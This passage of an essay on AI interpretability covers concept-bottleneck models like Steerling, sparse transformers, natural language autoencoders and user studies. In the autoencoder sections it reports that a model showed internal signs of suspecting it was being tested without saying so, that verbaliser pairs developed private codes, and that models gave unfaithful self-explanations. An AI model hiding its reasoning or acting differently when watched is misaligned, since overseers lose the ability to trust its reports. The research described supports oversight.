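- ε is the residual, defined as h − k − u, so it contains whatever the concepts miss.

Because the last step is linear, a token's score is the sum of what each part contributes. Suppose the model must fill the gap in "drizzle the salad with olive ___". "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.9, and its direction adds 2 points to the score for "oil" per unit of activation, so it contributes 1.8. If another labelled concept contributes 0.6, the unlabelled ones 1.1 and the residual 0.4, the score for "oil" is 3.9. Setting "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero with everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 1.8. The concepts therefore meet the criterion of Gao and colleagues.

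However, the sum is exact by definition, whatever the concepts are. If someone replaced every concept's direction with random numbers, the residual would make up the difference and the score for "oil" would still be 3.9. The sum is a useful explanation only if training makes the residual small and the concepts meaningful. Guide Labs adds loss terms that reward detecting the labelled concepts, push the unlabelled ones to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and penalise overlap between the two groups. Training also drops parts of the residual at random, so the model learns not to depend on it.

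Steerling's training also helps with the problem of unrealistic samples in LIME and SHAP. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, so a text with a hidden word resembles its training data. The same score for "oil" can therefore be traced to the words of the prompt by comparing each word with a blank like those used in training. Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but Guide Labs doesn't claim that those texts caused the output.

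### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out how much the concept layer hurts performance, Guide Labs trained next-token prediction models and diffusion models, both with and without the layer. For each of these four families, it looked for the model size with the lowest loss at several compute budgets. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct tokens.

As compute grows, models with the layer improve slightly faster than models without it. They would improve more slowly if the layer harmed performance more at larger scales. On the fitted curves, ten times the compute lowers the loss of next-token models by 13 percent without the layer and by 15 percent with it. For diffusion models the figures are about 12 and 15 percent. Guide Labs concludes that the layer worsens performance by a small, fixed amount. It suspects that the faster improvement is partly an artefact,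 because the library has the same number of concepts in every model. The layer takes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling, so the small models start at a disadvantage.

The compute budgets for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, though Guide Labs describes the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and there is no opaque model of the same size and training to compare it with. Guide Labs forecast Steerling's loss well from the smaller models (2.61, against an actual 2.72). This shows that interpretable models scale predictably, but not how much better an opaque model would have done with the same compute.

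Benchmarks don't settle this either. The table combines the compute estimates and scores from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The last column shows scores for versions trained to follow instructions, on a partly different set of tests.

| Model | Training compute | Average, base model | Average, instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
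| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of these peers, which is true of the average for the six base models (57.8). But LLaDA, the closest comparison, scored ten points higher than Steerling. It is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, though it used about twice the compute. Steerling's instruction version scored 26 percent below the average of its peers.

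Some of the gap comes from training choices unrelated to interpretability. Steerling's main training run included little mathematics and code, and for much of the run it hid too many tokens at once. A shorter second run that corrected both problems raised its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, by 17 points. There is no otherwise identical opaque model to compare Steerling with, so nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is due to the concept layer.

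All the models in the table are small. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many as Steerling used. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Introducing Clarity* (2026) announced a platform built on Steerling, and the platform opened to invited users in June.

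### How much bypasses the labelled concepts

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction by adding up the absolute values of the contributions. By this measure, concepts account for 87.6 percent of the base model's predictions and the residual accounts for 12.4 percent. In the instruction version, the residual's share is 10.7 percent.

These figures make the model look more readable than it is, because they count labelled and unlabelled concepts together. The unlabelled ones are named after training, from the tokens they promote most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives appealing examples, including one for British spellings and one for "you" in six languages. But on a coherence score computed from the model's own representations, most unlabelled concepts scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. Naming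 concepts this way is post hoc explanation, which the model was designed to avoid. The instruction training also increased the statistical overlap between the two groups, making it harder to tell which is responsible for an output.

Ignoring signs can also hide how much the residual matters. Suppose the labelled concepts add 3.0 points to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 2.9 and the residual adds 0.8. With signs ignored, the concepts' share is 5.9/6.7, or 88 percent. But the labelled and unlabelled concepts together add only 0.1 points, and the residual supplies the other 0.8 of the final 0.9.

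A more direct test is to remove the residual. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reported that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Yet when Guide Labs compared designs at about one billion parameters, the version without a residual lost so much capability that the company kept the residual. These results can both be true, since the announcement covered only some benchmarks and a finished model of a different size. But the design comparison is better evidence of whether a developer could do without the residual altogether.

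The main outside test of Steerling is in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), though it isn't wholly independent, because Barbiero commented on Guide Labs' manuscript. They left out the unlabelled concepts and measured how many labelled ones were needed to account for how Steerling's internal state responds to small changes. Their score runs from 0, where the chosen concepts account for everything, to 1, where they account for nothing. It fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts. On the same scale, the reasoning that Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, wrote alongside its answers scored above 0.8, so Steerling's concepts are much more closely tied to its predictions than Qwen2.5's written reasoning is to its own.

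Still, 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. The number also seems to conflict with Guide Labs' limit of 32 labelled concepts per position, unless the test bypassed that limit. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but became worse.

They also trained small models on children's stories, using 623 concepts. A model that had to predict from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque one (perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is split between). Adding a residual, a component that people can't interpret, closed most of the gap. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and they propose a residual that can't interfere with how the interpretable part learns. A user who switched off this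 residual would have the same interpretable model as if it had been trained without one. But that model would presumably predict about as badly as the one limited to concepts, because much of the accuracy comes from the residual.

### Testing the concepts by changing them

If Steerling's concepts work as described, a user should be able to steer the text by strengthening one of them. Guide Labs tests this by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in the later layers of the body. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appears and for quality.

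After the main training run, steering worked poorly. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them, and the quality of the text dropped. Because the model had not been steered during training, Guide Labs added short training phases that rewarded it for responding to steering. The average scores rose from 1.07 to 1.25 for the concept and from 0.97 to 1.06 for quality. On the earlier version, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality, so steering brings out the concept more strongly but produces worse text.

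The exact sum describes only the last step of the computation, so the early failure doesn't contradict it. The failure shows that knowing how a concept contributes to a token's score is not enough to predict how the rest of the network will respond when someone intervenes on that concept.

That last step is a small part of the model. As in the x-ray models of Koh and colleagues, everything before the concept layer is opaque, and Guide Labs says it doesn't claim the entire model is understandable. How the opaque layers produced "Mediterranean cuisine" hardly matters for a recipe, but their working matters more when the model solves a problem in several steps, because most of the labelled concepts are topics. If Steerling gets a sum wrong, a list of concepts headed by "arithmetic" won't show where the mistake happened.

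### Making the body sparse

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself interpretable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Each unit in an ordinary, dense transformer connects to many others, so tracing one behaviour soon involves most of the network. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero during training, which left each unit with only a few connections.

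They then looked for circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that can carry out a task after everything else is removed. For example, suppose the model has to end a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. A readable circuit might have one unit that detects an opening mark, another that registers whether it is single or double, and a connection that carries this information to the end of the quotation.

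On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. The researchers also removed only the circuit, leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance fell sharply, so the model was using the circuit. This is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than any match between outputs.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense one, a far larger increase than Steerling's. This is partly because ordinary chips gain little from weights that are zero. The method has so far produced only small models. A person also has to work out what each unit in a circuit does, whereas Steerling's labelled concepts have names before training begins.

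A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), looked for meaning in single weights. It covered a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation because they have no effect. But one weight can belong to many circuits and play a different part in each, so even a complete list of what each weight does would not by itself explain an output.

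Because sparse models require so much compute, OpenAI's researchers also looked for a way to use them on existing networks. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their internal states. Training required text prediction to keep working when the computation switched between sparse and dense layers. A researcher could then read a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridge to test whether changing it has the expected effect in the dense one. Here the sparse model is used to explain the dense network, which remains as opaque as before.

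## Using opaque networks to explain opaque networks

Ordinary language models lack Steerling's named concepts and a sparse transformer's small circuits, so they contain billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers increasingly use other language models to interpret these numbers. With this approach, neither the model being explained nor the one explaining it has to be interpretable, and nobody can follow how the explaining model arrives at its description of the other.

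### Labelling neurons

The practice began with single neurons, the units of a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the automated version to OpenAI researchers' 2023 work on the language model GPT-2. A language model reads the passages in which a neuron is most active and writes a label for what they have in common, such as "names of cities". A second model then uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of some new text. The closer these predictions are to the neuron's real activity, the higher the label's score.

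A label can score well without describing what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron is active on "Dallas", "Houston" and "El Paso". It might represent Texas, large cities in the southern United States, or just those three names, and all three labels would predict similar activity on most texts. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label that describes the neuron's function from one that describes something correlated with it. The second kind may fail when the texts change. Rudin's surrogate that predicts rearrest from race has the same weakness.

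### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of text activates a given pattern in the target's internal numbers?
- The target is completing "Paris is the capital of". If part of its internal state is swapped for the state it has on "Rome is the capital of", does its answer change, and to what?
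- The target has answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". Would it have answered differently without the hint?

The training answers for the first question were automated labels, so the explainer can learn any mistakes in them. For the other two questions, the researchers made the change and recorded what the target did, so those answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

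The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues scored descriptions of its internal states the same way as neuron labels, by the correlation between predicted and real activity. Descriptions from a trained copy of the target scored 0.50. Those from Llama-3.1-70B, about nine times larger, scored 0.34, and those from Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, scored 0.21. Reusing the label of the most similar known pattern scored 0.41.

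Li and colleagues attribute the copy's lead to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. But part of the lead comes from a difference in format. The larger model represents text with longer lists of numbers, so it needs an extra layer to translate the target's states into its own format. It scored only 0.13 when that layer started from random numbers, but 0.34 when the layer was trained beforehand. With the layer trained beforehand, it also matched the copy on a simpler test with patterns like those in the training data. The copy may have done better largely because the target's states were already in a format it could use.

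The copy also needed little training data. With 0.8 percent of the training patterns, it reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score.

On the swapping task, a trained Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64 percent of cases when Qwen was the target, and a trained Llama did so in 54 percent for the same target. But Qwen still got 60 percent right when the researchers withheld the state they were swapping in, so most of its success came from the prompt and the location of the swap. On the hint task, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did (33 percent against 18 percent), so a capable model can explain a weak model better than the weak model explains itself.

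Before training, Qwen almost never predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened about half the time. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention such influences in their ordinary explanations. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to explain why. Inserting the word "secretly" may change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". Training rewarded the model for mentioning the inserted word when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. But training on inserted words carried over only weakly to phrases that push the model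 towards a user's opinion, and only in one of the two models tested.

### Whether self-explanations help an observer

Most people who ask a chatbot for its reasons get an explanation from a model without this special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two facts, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

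gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Much of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, so almost nine tenths of the benefit was available from an outside model that had only the question and the answer. The remaining tenth is interesting because it appeared in every family, including one whose models write no hidden reasoning to draw on.

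Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car drive on again.

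The observers in this experiment were language models, and the explaining models had no obvious reason to hide anything in the cases used. Mayne and colleagues also stress that their score is an average, so any particular explanation may still be unreliable.

### Natural language autoencoders

An explanation that a model writes for a user may leave out whatever it was not trained to mention. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that works from the model's internal numbers instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. Here the code is English text. Training repeats four steps:

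1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record an activation, which is the list of numbers at one layer for one token.
2. A copy of the target, called the verbaliser, receives this list in place of a word and writes four or five snippets of text about it.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the snippets and outputs a new list of numbers.
4. The training algorithm compares the two lists. It rewards the verbaliser more the closer they are, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer still.

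The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is R² applied to activations. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of the error from always outputting the average activation.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial style. Anthropic's general-audience account, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved.

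The method has led researchers to at least one fault they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only apparent clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

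They also tested a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and it normally rhymed with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting lists to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with the new words about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

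### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests whether a text picks out a state, when it should test whether the text correctly describes what the state does. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region among the possible activations. If so, deleting the second claim doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed list.

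Experiments give reason to doubt that accurate reconstruction shows an explanation is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a public autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B by reversing 1,517 specific claims in its explanations, one at a time. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent of them. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter.

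Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only that reconstructor could use. The codes had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor, but true claims still affected its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, and found little evidence of any. But their test could miss codes of the kind Dingeto found, because a paraphrase of a false statement usually keeps the false claim.

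*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements about the text. The second explained 68 percent of the variance even though 99.3 percent of its claims were wrong, while the first explained 70 percent. This is probably because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word.

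The normal autoencoder in that experiment also did poorly, with only 7.6 percent of its claims correct. For Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme and 24 percent of claims about details were correct. Yet it explained less of the variance (61 percent), so the variance explained does not indicate which autoencoder's claims are more accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that explanations contain false claims at a rate that training doesn't reduce, that the verbaliser is itself a black box, and that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise users to look for themes that recur over several tokens and to confirm anything important by another method. In their own tests, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too irregular to use for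 checking individual claims.

These tests all cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text itself. Users most want claims about what the model is doing with that text, which are harder to check.

### Changing the state and watching the output

Researchers can check such claims with intervention tests. Šekrst and Geld take as their standard a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey's team traced a pattern that seemed to stand for Texas and became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first pattern had accompanied the word "Dallas" without affecting the answer, the model would still have answered "Austin".

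This test is also limited because the researchers found the patterns in a replacement network trained to imitate Haiku, and its internal workings may not match Haiku's. But they observed the effect in Haiku itself, and if the replacement were badly wrong, predictions based on it would probably have failed. Each analysis also takes a lot of human work.

The rabbit experiment is also an intervention test, but it may only show that adding anything related to mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model gave odd numbers much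 more often, although the edit did not ask for them. But the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that this state affects the choice, but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output would respond to the same edit in the same way. That limits what we can conclude about the model's beliefs, but the description was still tested by a prediction that could have failed. Their objection rules out the reconstruction score as evidence for a description, but does not undermine descriptions that have passed an intervention test.

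They propose to make such tests routine. A program would edit the part of an explanation that describes what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part, and users should treat it as unverified. If it does change, the program can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

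Newer results suggest that many descriptions would not help much with such predictions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including these autoencoders, predicted the effect of editing a prompt no better than a reader who had only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. In their own test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, results improved early on, but neither longer training nor better designs helped after that.

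Qwen3-8B did, however, judge a writer's native language and a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This advantage may disappear for a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what a model can work out from the original input.

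### Planting the rule in advance

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models to follow known rules. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a randomly chosen decision tree. Each case listed ten facts, of which the tree used between one and four. Some models were trained to state their true rule, some to state a false rule based on other facts, and some were not trained to explain their decisions.

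An investigating language model then saw ten cases with the target's decisions. Sometimes it also saw the target's explanations or the output of one tool for inspecting the target's internals. It wrote down its guess at the rule, and another model used that guess to decide the other 90 cases. The table shows how often those decisions matched the target's.

| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | Target explains truthfully | No training in explaining | Target explains falsely |
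|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined version of gradients. Asking the target worked best when its explanations of itself were truthful. When they weren't, gradients and relevance patching raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points. The other internal tools did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that some of them mostly detected which facts were present, whereas gradients showed which facts affected the decision. This is close to the distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does.

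The targets had only two billion parameters, and their rules used facts with clear names, so the results may not carry over to large models. Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder, and they did not test natural language autoencoders. Still, a company that sells a tool for looking inside models should have to show that it works better than asking the model, and *Pando* offers a way to show this.

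### Opaque explainers with independent checks

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Li's co-authors, argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that researchers should go much further and train specialised AI assistants to understand other models. They would choose a task that an assistant can do well only by learning how the target model works inside, such as predicting the results of interventions on that model. They would then train the assistant on a very large amount of data, until it was probably better than any human at the task.

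People would still need to extract the assistant's knowledge. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for claims that humans can test, or forcing its knowledge through a narrow channel that they can inspect. His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, in which one network compresses the target's activations into a short list of concepts and a second answers questions about the target using only that list. Steinhardt expects this approach to improve with more computing power and data, unlike analysis by hand.

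The narrow channel is a concept bottleneck, so it could suffer from leakage, much as Dingeto's pairs developed private codes. The case for such assistants therefore depends mainly on the testable claims.

The explainer's opacity matters little for those claims. In *Pando*, nobody could follow how the investigating model arrived at a rule, but anyone could compare the rule's predictions with held-out decisions. Likewise, once the researchers had found the badly translated training data, the theory about it didn't depend on trusting the verbaliser. Requiring a readable explainer in these cases would rule out useful leads and gain little.

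A simple procedure can check an opaque verbaliser's claims. Dingeto gave a small language model extra training to keep chosen facts about its input easy to read from its activations. A probe that computes only a weighted sum could then tell the verbaliser's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote explanations to make false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score, the probe still reached 0.95. The method requires changing the target model and covers only facts chosen in advance.

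Some of the most important claims have no such check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They became more frequent when the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards awareness of testing, and generally less frequent when the prompts looked more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way. Claims about hidden goals have a similar problem. Investigators using the autoencoder did uncover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to have one, but in that case there was a known answer to compare with. If the verbaliser describes such a motive in a commercial model,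 and no experiment can yet distinguish that reading from the alternatives, people have to rely on one opaque network's description of another.

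## What users, affected people and courts can do with each

Researchers can test an explanation by intervening on the model, but a judge, a doctor or a refused applicant usually has only the output and whatever came with it. Rudin argues that these people can do more with a model they can read, even if an opaque one is just as accurate. Experiments support part of this claim, but they also show that people often use readable models badly.

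### Facts the model lacks and errors in the form

A judge often knows things about a defendant that are not in any database. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine its score with that fact themselves. She suspects many judges don't know about the omission. If they could see the model, they would notice that it has no entry for seriousness.

Suppose a risk score adds one point for each earlier offence, and a defendant has three. The judge learns that all three came from a single evening and thinks they should count once. If she can see how the points are added, she can subtract two. If an opaque model gives her only a total, such as 7 out of 10, she can't tell how much the offences added. Someone with access to the model could rerun it with one offence instead of three, but that doesn't work for a fact the model has no input for, such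 as the details of the current crime. Seeing the points doesn't help the judge decide how many such a fact deserves either, but she can see which related facts are already included, so she is less likely to count the same thing twice.

Rudin also argues that longer forms are more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of 130-entry COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 percent of forms that record only the three facts in the CORELS rule list. Rudin reports that such errors sometimes determine bail decisions, so two identical people can get different outcomes by chance.

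The 1 percent is an assumption. Many errors in a long form probably change the score very little, whereas a wrong number of prior offences can reverse the rule list's prediction. The better reason to prefer the short list is that its errors are easier to find. A defendant can check three facts and work out whether correcting one would change the result. With a secret formula, he can correct the form but can't tell whether the error mattered. This is an objection to long forms and secrecy more than to neural networks, since a network could have three inputs and an additive model could have 130 curves.

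A visible model also shows people more ways to change a decision. For example, the lender's formula gave an applicant 42 points when she needed 50. It adds half a point per $1,000 of income and subtracts one point per $1,000 of debt, so she can see that she would qualify by paying off $8,000, earning $16,000 more, or paying off $4,000 and earning $8,000 more. A counterfactual explanation of an opaque model might give her only one of these options. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, because it depends on circumstances outside the database. A bank could meet much of this objection by letting applicants try out changes on its opaque model, though they would have to guess which changes to try.

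### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

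In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model outperformed the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a figure converted from the published test statistic. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although participants would on average have done better by copying the model. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even at guessing the model's predictions.

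To test whether people catch the model's mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's corrections of such prices. The effects are again converted from the test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights |
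|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrections smaller by 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Smaller by 0.34 |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Smaller by about 0.36 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

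Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights overloaded them with information. This fits the fourth experiment, where a warning removed most of the harm. The participants were laypeople using one linear model, and a judge who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. The researchers designed the test by reading the weight for bathrooms and working out where the model would fail. A visible model may therefore help an auditor or expert witness looking for faults more than it helps someone busy making a decision.

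In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared readable models with opaque ones. They surveyed 168 education workers about a model that predicts which students will fail, and 168 real estate workers about one that predicts which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each participant saw an opaque model, with or without a SHAP chart, and a readable one, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Participants had to predict the model's output for one case and name the feature that most influenced its predictions overall.

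The readable models did not do significantly better on either task, and participants found them more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree chose the feature at the top as the most important, even though the instructions indicated otherwise.

The surveys are weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each comparison had only 160 answers per kind of model, so it could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Even participants with an opaque model got a ranking of its features. Bell and colleagues concede that the second task confused people, because it showed them one case but asked about the whole model. The surveys still show that people may fail to use a tree correctly even when they could follow every branch.

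Seeing how a model works can also make people less willing to follow it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company. MIT Sloan reports that employees accepted advice more often from an uninterpretable model, which was harder to question. This helps only if the advice they would have questioned was right. Following a model, relying on it only when it is right and making better decisions are different outcomes. The visible two-feature model helped people predict what the model would do, but it did not make them follow good advice more closely, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting bad advice.

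### Adding explanations to an opaque model's advice

Lago and colleagues judge an explanation's usefulness by its effect on how well people do their task. Most trials with opaque models test this by giving people the same advice with and without an explanation.

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest x-rays. They received advice from a normal AI for three cases and from a deliberately biased one for three others, and about half also saw image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased AI relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

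Other trials tested explanations of AI advice without such a planted bias. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map added. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists with and without explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with heatmap or text explanations. They gave another 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, and one group of 20 got explanations written by ChatGPT.

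| Task | Participants | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, normal AI | 457 clinicians | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI | The same clinicians | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 27 people | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Logic questions | Two groups of 20 | 48.5% | 72.5% |

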